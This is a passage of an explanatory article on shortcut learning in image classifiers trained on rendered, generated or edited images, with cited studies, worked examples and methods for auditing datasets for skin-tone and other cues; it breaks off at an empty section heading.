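# Shortcut learning from synthetic images

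## What a shortcut is and why training settles on one

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model gives right answers for a reason that has little to do with its task. A developer who wants a model to find hands in pictures collects images with and without hands, labels them, and lets an optimisation procedure adjust the model until its answers match the labels. Suppose skin colour appears only in the images with hands. A model that reacts to the colour then matches the labels just as well as one that recognises hands, and it continues to do so as long as new images come from the same source. With images from elsewhere, it can miss a darker or gloved hand, or mistake a wooden table for a hand.

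The problem is older than artificial training images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows in unusual places such as a beach. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Artificial images make such coincidences easier to produce, because whoever sets up the scene decides, often without noticing, which things appear together, and a script then repeats that decision 10,000 times, more consistently than a photographer easily could.

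Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails where the cue it relies on no longer accompanies the label. The intended concept is the property that the developers want the model to recognise, such as "a hand is present". A nuisance factor is anything that varies between images without changing the correct label, such as lighting, background or skin colour. Whether something is a nuisance factor depends on the task. Skin colour is one for a hand detector, but an app that matches make-up needs to measure it. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a nuisance factor and the label that holds in the dataset but not in use. A model trained on a dataset with such a correlation may learn a shortcut from it, but not every model does.

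Synthetic images are artificial training images, which can be rendered, generated or edited. Rendered images are computed by a graphics program from a 3D model, in which a person or script has set the shapes, materials, lamps and camera. Generated images come from a trained generative model, such as a GAN (generative adversarial network, a generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real pictures) or a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. Edited images are photographs that someone has altered, for instance by recolouring an object or pasting it onto another background. All three methods can introduce shortcuts. The cause may be a default skin material that nobody changed in a render, a regularity in the pictures used to train a generator, or an edit made to the images of only one class.

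### Why more test images of the same kind do not help

Researchers usually test a trained model on labelled images held back from training. This catches overfitting, where a model has memorised its training images and fails on new ones, but it does not catch shortcuts. Splitting the images at random gives the training and test sets the same distribution (i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed), so whatever accompanies the label in the training set also accompanies it in the test set.

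Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the categories, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the training pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass a test on pictures from the same source, and adding more such pictures would not distinguish them.

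The same thing happens in a hand detector, here with constructed numbers. A developer trains on 10,000 renders. Half of them show a light-skinned hand, and the other half show scenes with no hand and no skin-coloured object. The rule "skin colour present" scores 100%, and so does the rule "hand shape present". The developer now puts the detector to use on 2,000 real images, 1,000 with hands and 1,000 without. If the model has learned the colour rule, the results are these:

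| Images in use | Number | Answer of the colour rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, bare hands | 500 | hand | 500 |
| Darker hands | 300 | no hand | 0 |
| Gloved hands | 200 | no hand | 0 |
| No hand, but a face or wood of that colour | 250 | hand | 0 |
| No hand and nothing of that colour | 750 | no hand | 750 |
| All | 2,000 | | 1,250 |

The detector finds 50% of the hands and scores 62.5% overall. A third of its alarms are false, 250 out of 750. The synthetic-to-real gap, which is the difference between a model's score on synthetic test images and its score on real ones, is 37.5 percentage points. The overall score doesn't show that accuracy is 100% on light hands and zero on darker ones. The worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is therefore zero.

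Testing on more held-out renders would not have revealed this. If the developer had tested on 2,000 more and found no mistakes, they could have correctly concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate on such renders was below about 0.15%, but that bound would not apply to gloves.

Real images, or images from another generator, expose the shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the label in them. If the developer had photographed light-skinned colleagues in front of a white wall, the colour rule would again have scored 100%. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in image classifiers that relied on particular spatial frequencies, roughly how coarse or fine the patterns in a picture are. A test set from another source that still contained those frequencies could make the classifiers seem to generalise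 better than they did.

### Tanks and coloured digits

The best-known example of the problem is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army had a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It worked on held-out photographs but failed in the field, because the tanks had all been photographed in one kind of weather and the empty forests in another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, found no primary source. The versions differ on whether the network had learned to detect cloud, the time of day, or the way a laboratory developed the film. The essay traces the story's likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early work on neural networks, and adds that the researchers had built their dataset to avoid the flaw. It also argues that the danger is real but smaller than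 the story suggests.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later set out to reproduce the failure. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and fine-tuned CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, to tell them apart. The classifier separated the training images perfectly. It failed to do so on similar but less biased images, and of 30 randomly drawn examples, more of those ranked on the "tank" side lacked a tank than had one. Because the failure was produced deliberately, the result shows that a modern pre-trained network can fail this way, but not how often one does.

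Coloured digits give a cleaner measurement. MNIST is a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and in its coloured versions each digit is coloured according to its class. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained a large network (ResNet-56) on such images. It classified 99.9% of coloured test digits correctly, but only 38.4% of regular ones. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the network had learned something about shape, but far less than one would infer from its score on coloured digits.

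Dagaev and colleagues trained a simple classifier, softmax regression, on the same images. On coloured digits, its accuracy came within 2.9 percentage points of the large network's. They proposed treating such a small gap as a warning, because if a model that can only learn superficial patterns does almost as well as a powerful one, both may be relying on a superficial pattern. Digits make a small gap more likely, since simple classifiers do fairly well on them even without colour. In a second experiment, on natural images with an added texture cue, the simple model reached 70.1% accuracy and the large one 88.0%. On the regular images, they fell to 8.5% and 41.4%.

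### A logistic model with two features

A model small enough to work through by hand gives a first explanation of why training ends up with colour when shape fits the labels equally well. Let the label be +1 for a hand and −1 for no hand. The model takes two numbers as input, a colour value of +2 or −2 and a shape value of +1 or −1. In the training data, both always have the same sign as the label, so either one predicts it perfectly. They differ only in size. Colour is larger to represent the fact that it covers many pixels and takes little computation to extract.

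The model multiplies colour by a weight u and shape by a weight v, then adds the products to get a score. A positive score means "hand". Logistic regression trains the weights by reducing the loss log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the label times the score, which equals 2u + v for every image in this data. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls when that weight rises. This rate is 2/(1 + e^m) for u and 1/(1 + e^m) for v.

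The rate for colour is twice the rate for shape at every step, whatever m is. With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives u = 0.1 and v = 0.05, and the second gives about 0.188 and 0.094. Both weights keep growing for as long as training lasts, and u stays at twice v. On an ordinary training image with a hand, colour contributes 2u = 4v to the score and shape contributes v, so colour supplies 80% of the score.

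A hand of the "wrong" colour has a colour value of −2 and a shape value of +1. Its score is −4v + v = −3v, so the model rejects it. A piece of wood of the "right" colour scores +3v, so the model accepts it as a hand. The model does make some use of shape. A hand with a colour value of 0, halfway between the two, scores v and still counts as a hand, though with a fifth of the usual score. But when colour and shape point to different answers, the model follows colour, and longer training only makes it more confident in its wrong answers.

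The advantage grows with the square of the size. If colour takes the values +a and −a, its weight is a times that of shape and its contribution is a² times that of shape, because larger values make the weight grow faster and are then multiplied by it. Colour and shape contribute equally when their values are the same size, but colour contributes 80% of the total when its values are twice as large and 90% when they are three times as large.

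In this tiny model, a few hands of the other colour would eventually make the model use shape, because only shape then fits all the examples. Larger models can fit every example and still rely on the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input determined the label, another was a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and the other 298 were noise. The trained model classified every training example correctly, but on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, which is worse than chance.

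The model had used the shortcut for the majority and had fitted the noise to cover the hundred or so exceptions. Puli and colleagues traced this to the max-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches when a linear model can separate the classes completely. Among all weightings that put every training example on the right side of the boundary by at least a fixed margin, this solution has the smallest weights. A large input needs only a small weight, so in this set-up, using the shortcut and memorising the minority through noise takes smaller weights than using the reliable input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, which leaves plenty of room for memorising.

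Their remedy was a family of loss functions that discourage oversized margins, and it reduced shortcut reliance in several vision and language tasks. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) showed analytically that in linear networks the shortcut can still dominate the decision boundary after such a correction, so margins cannot be the whole explanation. Their analysis divides training into many separate directions, along each of which the error shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η the learning rate and λ a number that depends on the data and the network. When most training images share a cue, the cue's direction has a large λ, so training fits it early. That direction also keeps a larger influence after training, because images within each cluster differ from one another.

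Lim and colleagues checked the pattern on more realistic networks, including the widely used ResNet-18, and on familiar biased datasets of coloured digits, birds on matching backgrounds, and celebrity faces in which most of the blonde people are women. In most of these datasets the cue accompanied the label in 95% of the training images, but in a carelessly made set of renders it can do so in every image.

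### Predictive features and available ones

The constructed model relies on a difference between two properties of a feature, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the labels in the training set, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. In the hand example, colour and shape are equally predictive, but colour is more available.

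Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could independently set how predictive each feature was of the label and how available it was to the network. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the more available feature even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased this way.

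In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square each helped predict the label, and the size of each shape determined its availability. A ResNet-18 tended to rely on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. In another experiment, with photographs of birds, the networks relied on the background more than its predictivity warranted. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds whose background suggested the wrong class. A colour that fills a large part of an image is therefore a likely shortcut even when shape predicts the label slightly better.

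Their theory gives a rough estimate of how much greater availability can make up for lower predictivity. For wide two-layer networks, and under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and a measure of predictivity. That measure is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 at 85%, and 0.25 at 60%. An 85% feature therefore overtakes a 90% feature once it is about 1.24 times as available, while a 60% feature would need to be about five times as available. The formula indicates which feature networks tend to favor, but it isn't a forecast for a particular network.

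Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of the availability bias, which seems to conflict with the logistic model above, since logistic regression is linear. The results differ because their features were noisy and did not fully determine the label, so one weighting fitted best, and doubling the size of a feature halved its weight. In the constructed example, colour and shape always predict the same label, so infinitely many weightings separate the classes, and feature size determines which one training reaches. The two-feature model therefore describes how training chooses among weightings that all separate the classes, as happens in a dataset where every hand has the same colour. Networks with nonlinear units show the bias even without such a choice, so the two-feature model, if anything, understates it.

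### Simplicity bias, and how far it goes

Availability overlaps with the older idea of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training procedures to arrive at simple functions. Researchers had mostly credited this bias with the good performance of neural networks on new data, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) described its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They gave the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour gets almost everything right except polar bears, while a rule based on shape could be nearly perfect but has to be more complicated. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of that feature.

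In their main image experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked two pictures into one, with a handwritten zero or one above a CIFAR-10 photograph. The photograph showed a car whenever the digit was zero and a truck whenever it was one, so either part was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then randomly swapped one part at a time between images. Swapping the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while swapping the photographs changed neither their accuracy nor the distribution of their scores. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, which shows that the photographs were learnable.

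In a separate experiment with artificial number data, the simple feature was 95% predictive and the complex ones were 100% predictive. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the networks reached 100%. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the same feature.

Early demonstrations of so extreme a bias used assembled datasets like these, where the features are known exactly, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) pointed out. The paper then established the effect rigorously for networks with a single hidden layer. In the same year, Wang and colleagues showed that which features count as "simple" depends on the data. They made four artificial datasets in which one class stood out by its spatial frequencies, using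 a different frequency band each time. The networks learned that class first in all four, even when only the finest patterns marked it. In natural images, the shortcuts could be textures or shapes. A developer therefore cannot assume that the shortcut will be colour, because whatever sets the classes apart most clearly is a candidate. Larger networks and common forms of data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images, did not remove the problem.

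*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked digits and photographs and reports that networks generally do attend to the photograph, if the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the network are taken as its most important features. This counts against the view that networks ignore the harder feature completely. It need not contradict the scrambling experiment, since a network might carry information about the photograph that doesn't affect its ordinary answers, but it is a reason to hesitate before saying that the intended concept was never learned.

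*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes how the role of simplicity bias differs between types of image task, rather than treating the bias as always good or always bad. It also notes that the bias is still hard to compare between large models on the same task. Most older measures need carefully controlled datasets, so the strongest evidence comes from problems much simpler than classifying everyday photographs.

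### When more data dislodges a shortcut

A developer might hope that sheer quantity will settle the matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when that hope is reasonable. They treat learning as compression. Someone who wants to transmit the labels of a dataset as briefly as possible must send a rule, which costs a certain number of bits, and then whatever corrections the rule leaves necessary, which cost some bits per image. The total is

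cost of the rule + number of images × cost of corrections per image.

A simple shortcut is a rule that takes few bits to describe. With few images, that saving outweighs the extra bits needed to correct the rule's errors, so an idealised learner that minimises the total will use the shortcut. With many images, the corrections make up most of the total, and the learner switches to a more complex rule if that rule predicts better. It switches when the number of images exceeds the extra bits needed to describe the complex rule divided by the bits that rule saves per image. For example, if a shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule (an invented figure) and saves a hundredth of a bit per image, the learner needs more than a million images to switch.

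In the hand example, colour and shape predict the training labels equally well, so the saving is zero. On this account, no number of similar renders would lead the model to use shape instead of colour. Adding variety to the renders is meant to provide images in which colour predicts the label less well than shape does.

The theory also implies that more data can hurt. If a complicated cue predicts the training labels better than the intended concept does, a learner will ignore the cue when it has few images and use it when it has many. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with coloured digits that also carried small watermark patterns, which a network could exploit only by memorising many of them. They report that real networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. The test used only one semi-artificial benchmark, and actual training only approximates the ideal compressor,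 but the conclusion about ties does not depend on fine detail.

### Equal scores, different models

When several rules fit equally well, the problem is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data. These models may behave quite differently elsewhere.

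To show this, they trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They could predict little about a run's accuracy on the pixelated images from its accuracy on the ordinary ones.

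D'Amour and colleagues distinguished this from a conflict built into the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and a classifier trained on such photographs came to rely on the ink. The marks reflect some of the doctor's judgement, which may draw on things the camera did not record, so a classifier that ignores them could well score lower on similar photographs. Its makers would have to give up some measured accuracy to get the behaviour they want. The hand detector could use the shape rule without losing accuracy, since that rule also scores 100% on the renders, but nothing in the data or the score favours it over the shortcut.

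Underspecification alone does not determine which of the equally good models training will produce, so the outcome may depend partly on chance. The work on availability and simplicity suggests that models relying on large, easily extracted features are more likely, but not guaranteed. Two runs on identical renders may rely on colour to different degrees, so examining one does not show how much the other relies on it.

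### Three claims about skin colour

Suppose a tester finds that a hand detector misses more dark hands than light ones. Accounts of such a finding easily confuse a claim about the model's decision rule (it uses skin colour to detect people or hands), a claim about the dataset (skin tone correlates with the label in the training data) and a claim about the test scores (the model is less accurate on some skin tones). Each claim can be true while the others are false.

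The model uses skin colour if its output would change when the colour changed and everything else stayed the same. The direct evidence for this is a counterfactual pair, two images that differ in only one factor. Comparing accuracy across skin tones is no substitute, because a detector could respond to the whole range of human skin colours and do equally well on all of them while still relying on colour as a shortcut. It would still miss gloved hands and mistake wooden spoons for hands.

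A correlation between skin tone and label can be found by counting images, without a model. If a program is trained to tell a fist from an open palm on renders where every fist uses a dark hand model and every palm a light one, tone predicts the gesture perfectly. Whether a network exploits this depends on its design and on how easily it can detect the tone. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the position shortcut in their star and moon problem, although the correlation was there. Even with a balanced dataset, a network may use a colour cue it learned in earlier training on other pictures.

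An accuracy gap between dark and light hands can have many causes other than a shortcut. A dark hand may stand out less from its background in a dim room, so a detector that relies entirely on outlines will miss it more often. The training set may also contain fewer dark hands, in less varied poses, even if skin tone and label are unrelated.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the final stage of a skin-condition classifier ten times, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy within individual skin types varied more from run to run than overall accuracy did, so a tester would have found a larger gap between skin types in some of the ten than in others. All ten had learned from the same images, so a correlation in the dataset cannot by itself explain why the gap differed.

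The variation looked systematic for one group, type IV on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types (798 test images, p = 0.03). For type V, with 109 images, sampling noise was enough to explain it. The paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

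## Checking a synthetic dataset for cues that give away the label

Before training a model, a developer can detect a correlation between a nuisance factor and the label by counting images. The developer writes down the intended concept, lists the nuisance factors, records each factor for every image, and measures how well each factor alone predicts the label. With synthetic images, the developer can often fix a problem quickly by changing a line in a script and rendering again.

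The intended concept needs a definition precise enough to settle doubtful cases. "A hand is present" doesn't specify whether a gloved hand, a mannequin's hand or a hand on a poster counts. The answers determine which factors are nuisances. If the detector should find gloved hands, skin colour is a nuisance factor, but if it should find only bare hands, visible skin is part of the concept.

The list of factors should include everything that can vary in production, even things nobody would notice in the picture. For hands, that means skin tone, sleeves, jewellery, lamps, background, camera angle, position in the frame, the 3D model the script loaded, image size and file format. If the dataset mixes photographs with synthetic images, the list should also include each image's origin.

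A rendering script sets most of these values, so it can save them in a file next to the image. With an image generator, the only record is the prompt, which describes what the developer asked for and may not match the image. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested three open generators with prompts that specified a skin tone. FLUX.1-dev tended to produce darker skin when the prompt mentioned braided hair, even when "pale" was the only word about skin tone. Someone therefore has to measure these values in the generated images themselves.

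### A worked table

Suppose a developer has rendered 10,000 hands to train a model that tells fists from open palms. Sorting them by skin tone gives this table (the numbers are constructed):

| Skin tone | Fists | Palms | Best guess from tone alone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1,000 | 3,000 | palm | 3,000 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 1,500 | either | 1,500 |
| Dark | 2,500 | 500 | fist | 2,500 |
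| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | | 7,000 |

Guessing the gesture from skin tone alone would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The developer can remove the correlation by rendering 2,000 more fists with light skin and 2,000 more palms with dark skin, so that each skin tone has equal numbers of both gestures.

Mutual information measures the same thing in bits. With equal numbers of fists and palms, the uncertainty about the gesture is 1 bit. It is 0.81 bits among the light hands, which split three to one, 1 bit among the medium hands, and 0.65 bits among the dark hands. The average, weighted by the share of images in each row, is 0.82 bits, so knowing the tone removes 0.18 bits of uncertainty.

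A significance test is a poor substitute for either number, because large datasets make trivial differences statistically significant. If 52% of 5,000 fists and 50% of 5,000 palms were dark, the difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.046), but the rule "dark means fist" would be right only 51% of the time.

Tables work for factors with a few values. For a continuous factor such as brightness, the developer can train a small classifier, such as a shallow decision tree, on that factor alone. This also catches patterns that an average would hide. If half the fists are very bright, the other half very dark, and all the palms in between, the average brightness of fists and palms can be the same, but a tree with two thresholds separates them perfectly. The classifier needs to be tested on images it was not trained on, because it can memorise the labels from a factor with thousands of values, such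 as the name of the background file.

A pair of factors can give the label away even when neither factor does so alone. In the star and moon problem of Geirhos and colleagues, each class occupied two diagonally opposite corners, so the label could always be predicted from vertical and horizontal position together, but not from either one separately. It is therefore worth also giving the small classifier pairs of factors, at least those that the same part of the script controls.

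The best single-factor score can also serve later as a baseline for the trained model. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”* covers a University of Warwick study of software that predicts tumour biomarkers from microscope images, using samples from more than 8,000 patients. On some of the tasks, the models scored just over 80%, but predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assign, scored about 75%, so most of the models' score was available without any biomarker-specific signal. The models' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only within subgroups, such as high-grade tumours.

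### Measuring skin tone

To put skin tone in a table, the developer needs a way to measure it. The individual typology angle (ITA) computes a number from the colour of a patch of skin. It uses two coordinates of the CIELAB colour space: L*, which is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b*, which is negative for bluish colours and positive for yellowish ones. The formula is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π.

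A patch with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an angle of arctan(15/18) × 180/π, or about 39.8°. Higher angles mean lighter skin. In a common grouping, skin between 28° and 41° is intermediate, and skin between −30° and 10° is brown.

The angle depends heavily on lighting. CIELAB lightness grows roughly with the cube root of the light, so halving the light on the patch multiplies both L* + 16 and b* by 0.794 if the camera does not compensate. L* falls to 48.3 and b* to 14.3, which gives an angle of −6.8° and moves the same skin from intermediate to brown. The colour of the lamp also affects the angle. A yellowish lamp that raised b* to 30 and left L* at 65 would lower the angle to 26.6°. Under a bluish lamp, b* can drop below zero, and the formula then returns a strongly negative angle for light skin.

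In a rendered dataset, the developer can measure each skin material once under a fixed neutral lamp, so that scene lighting doesn't affect the measurement. The finished images are still worth measuring, because the model receives only those. Even if skin materials are perfectly balanced across labels, fists can look darker than other hand poses if the script happens to put them in dimmer rooms.

Dermatologists use the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and researchers have adopted them as a rough scale of skin colour. Ellis Monk's scale has ten steps, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) presents it as an alternative that Google has built into a system for research on skin-tone bias. The choice between the two scales may matter little for detecting a large skew. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026)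 measured four image generators on both scales, before and after prompts meant to correct their skew, and found consistent shifts.

People usually assign these steps by eye, and a dim picture can mislead a rater just as it lowers the angle. Raters also disagree with one another. *Are generative models fair?* reports that in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 dermatology photographs, two to five people rated each picture until they reached the desired level of agreement. This took 72,277 ratings, or more than four per picture.

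Random rating errors make a cue look weaker than it is. If every fist has dark skin and every palm has light skin, but raters record the wrong tone for 20% of the images, tone appears to predict the gesture only 80% of the time. Systematic errors can create a correlation that isn't in the skin materials. For instance, if most fists are in shadow, raters may record their skin as darker than it is. Showing raters a small crop of skin, without the gesture or the room, at least keeps the label from influencing the rating.

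### Defaults in 3D libraries and image generators

A small 3D library can produce a correlation between label and appearance by chance. Suppose the developer has six hand models, three posed as fists and three as palms, and each model comes with its own skin texture, which is equally likely to be light or dark. In 69% of such libraries, the two gestures have different numbers of dark models. With equally many images per model, skin tone alone then predicts the gesture at least two-thirds of the time. Rendering 10,000 images from these models doesn't remove the correlation, because only six random choices determined the tones.

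Text-to-image models have default skin tones, which appear when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, with such prompts. More than 96% of the people in the images were classified as white. After a colour correction intended to remove the effect of lighting, almost none of the skin in the GPT model's images was Fitzpatrick type IV to VI.

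Other tests found skin-tone skews of different sizes. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* tested DALL·E 3, Gemini, Leonardo AI and Midjourney on pictures of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff. On average, 70.7% of the people had light skin, 26.5% medium and 2.9% dark. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* found that Imagen-4 Fast varied skin tone least of the models tested, and that its images were lighter on average than those of Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In an older test, *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*, only one of 200 medical images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney showed dark skin. These studies used categories and prompts too different to rank all the generators, but darker skin was rare in the pictures of hospital staff and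 in the older medical images, as it was in those from GPT Image 1.5.

Whether a skew becomes a cue depends on the task. If a model has to tell fists from palms and 97% of the hands in both classes are light-skinned, skin tone predicts almost nothing about the label, although the model will see few dark-skinned hands. In a hand detector, the same skew is enough to create a cue, because light skin is common in the images with hands and may be absent from the rest. For tasks that compare kinds of people, the generator may draw different skin tones for different labels. In the pictures of hospital staff, the people in senior and leadership roles were almost exclusively light-skinned, so a model trained on those pictures to recognise rank could use skin tone.

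### What GANs copied from skin-lesion photographs

A generator can also learn a correlation from its training photographs. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) examined this with photographs of benign and malignant lesions from the public ISIC archive. Some of these photographs show a black frame, dark corners, rulers, hair or pen marks, none of which are part of the lesion.

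The researchers trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN suited to small datasets, in two ways. One GAN learned both classes and took the desired label as an input (a conditional GAN). For the other version, they trained a separate, unconditional GAN on each class. A trained annotator then marked the artefacts in 6,000 images, 1,000 of each class from each source. The counts for frames were these, with the accuracy in the last column computed from them:

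| Source of the images | Benign with frame | Malignant with frame | Accuracy of "frame means malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 of 1,000 | 251 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Conditional GAN | 84 of 1,000 | 365 of 1,000 | 64% |
| Unconditional GANs | 78 of 1,000 | 381 of 1,000 | 65% |

Both kinds of GAN reproduced the correlation. The ratio of malignant to benign frames hardly changed (4.4 in the real images, 4.3 and 4.9 in the synthetic ones), but frames became a more useful cue because more of the synthetic images had one. In the generated benign images, the frames were tiny or barely visible, while the malignant images had large round frames or strongly darkened corners. A developer who recorded only whether each image had a frame would have missed that large black frames now occurred only in malignant images.

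Rarer artefacts mostly became less common in the generated images. Short hair appeared in 96 of the 2,000 real images but in only 16 from the conditional GAN and 20 from the unconditional GANs. Rulers were more common with malignant lesions in the real images (287 against 211), but with benign ones in the images from the conditional GAN (186 against 110) and the unconditional GANs (94 against 41). Counting an artefact in the source photographs therefore does not show how common it will be in the generated images, or even which class will have more of it.

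Mikołajczyk and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on these images relied on the artefacts. They pasted frames onto about 7,500 real test images and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. After training on real images alone, it changed 129 answers on average. Adding 15,000 malignant images from the unconditional GAN reduced this to 59, while adding images from the conditional GAN raised it to 223. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images changed the most answers, 290 for the conditional GAN and 413 for the unconditional ones. The count after training on real images alone varied widely across the five frames (the standard deviation was 119), so the drop to 59 is weak evidence that synthetic images made the classifier more robust. But classifiers trained partly on generated images with a stronger cue did not always rely on it more.

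Balancing a generator's training data doesn't guarantee that it reproduces both groups equally well. *Are generative models fair?* tested this by training a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, on Fitzpatrick17k photographs, half with light skin and half with dark. The experiment was repeated ten times, and the reconstructions of dark skin were still less accurate. The cause is unclear, and the specific skin conditions differed between the two groups. Sharpness is therefore another factor for developers to record, since a dataset can contain equally many light and dark hands and still show the dark ones less clearly.

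### Stereo images that match too well

Rendering can also introduce a cue by leaving out the imperfections of real cameras. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and nearby objects shift more between them than distant ones. A stereo-matching network estimates this shift, called disparity, by matching each pixel in the left picture to the corresponding point in the right one. Depth can then be calculated from the disparity.

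In a rendered stereo pair, a point has nearly the same colour in both images, because the same program computes them with identical virtual lamps and cameras. The network can therefore match points by their equal colours. In real pairs, the colours differ more because the two lenses and sensors differ slightly and reflections change with the viewing angle. Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Domain Robustness in Stereo Matching Networks by Removing Shortcut Learning*, compared corresponding pixels and found larger colour differences in two real datasets than in two synthetic ones.

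This cue lies in the colour difference between matching pixels. A table of colours against depths would not reveal it, because no particular colour goes with a particular depth. A developer has to think of checking the difference, but it is then easy to measure in a render, where the correct matches are known exactly.

The remedy was to change the colours of the two training views separately. For each view, Chuah and colleagues drew a brightness factor between 0.4 and 2.0, and factors for contrast and saturation between 0.5 and 1.5. Equal colours then no longer marked a match. They also altered the colour of a few random patches in one view and added noise there, because synthetic objects have overly simple surfaces. They trained two networks, PSMNet and GwcNet, on synthetic images only and tested them on KITTI 2015, a set of real driving scenes:

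| Change to the training images | Error, PSMNet | Error, GwcNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Random patches | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Separate recolouring | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Both | 4.0% | 3.8% |

Recolouring accounts for most of the improvement, but it also adds variety to the training images in general, so the table alone does not prove that the networks had been matching colours. A year later, the group tested this more directly in *ITSA* (Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2022). They took networks trained on ordinary renders and recoloured the two views of synthetic test images separately, leaving the scenes and their geometry unchanged. PSMNet's average error rose from 1.38 to 13.98 pixels, and GwcNet's rose from 0.85 to 3.13. The error of a third network, CFNet, whose training had already included such recolouring, rose only from 1.00 to 1.34.

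The 2022 paper also proposed a remedy that does not require identifying the shortcut, which is often hard to do in advance. During training, the method finds the small change to an image that would most alter the features the network extracts from it. It applies that change and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between the old and new features. This pushes the network towards features that small changes do not disturb. The researchers trained PSMNet on a single synthetic dataset and measured the share of pixels in KITTI 2015 whose disparity was wrong by more than three pixels. This was 29.3% with ordinary training, 8.6% with the altered images alone and 5.8% with the penalty added. On the similar KITTI 2012, the full method reduced the share from 27.4% to 5.2%.

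The method assumes that small changes to the image disrupt shortcuts. This is true of an exact colour match between two views, but less clearly true of a large patch of skin colour, which would survive most small changes. The stereo results therefore do not establish that the method would repair a hand detector. Even in stereo matching, errors remained large in heavy rain and very low light.

### An audit tool for medical datasets

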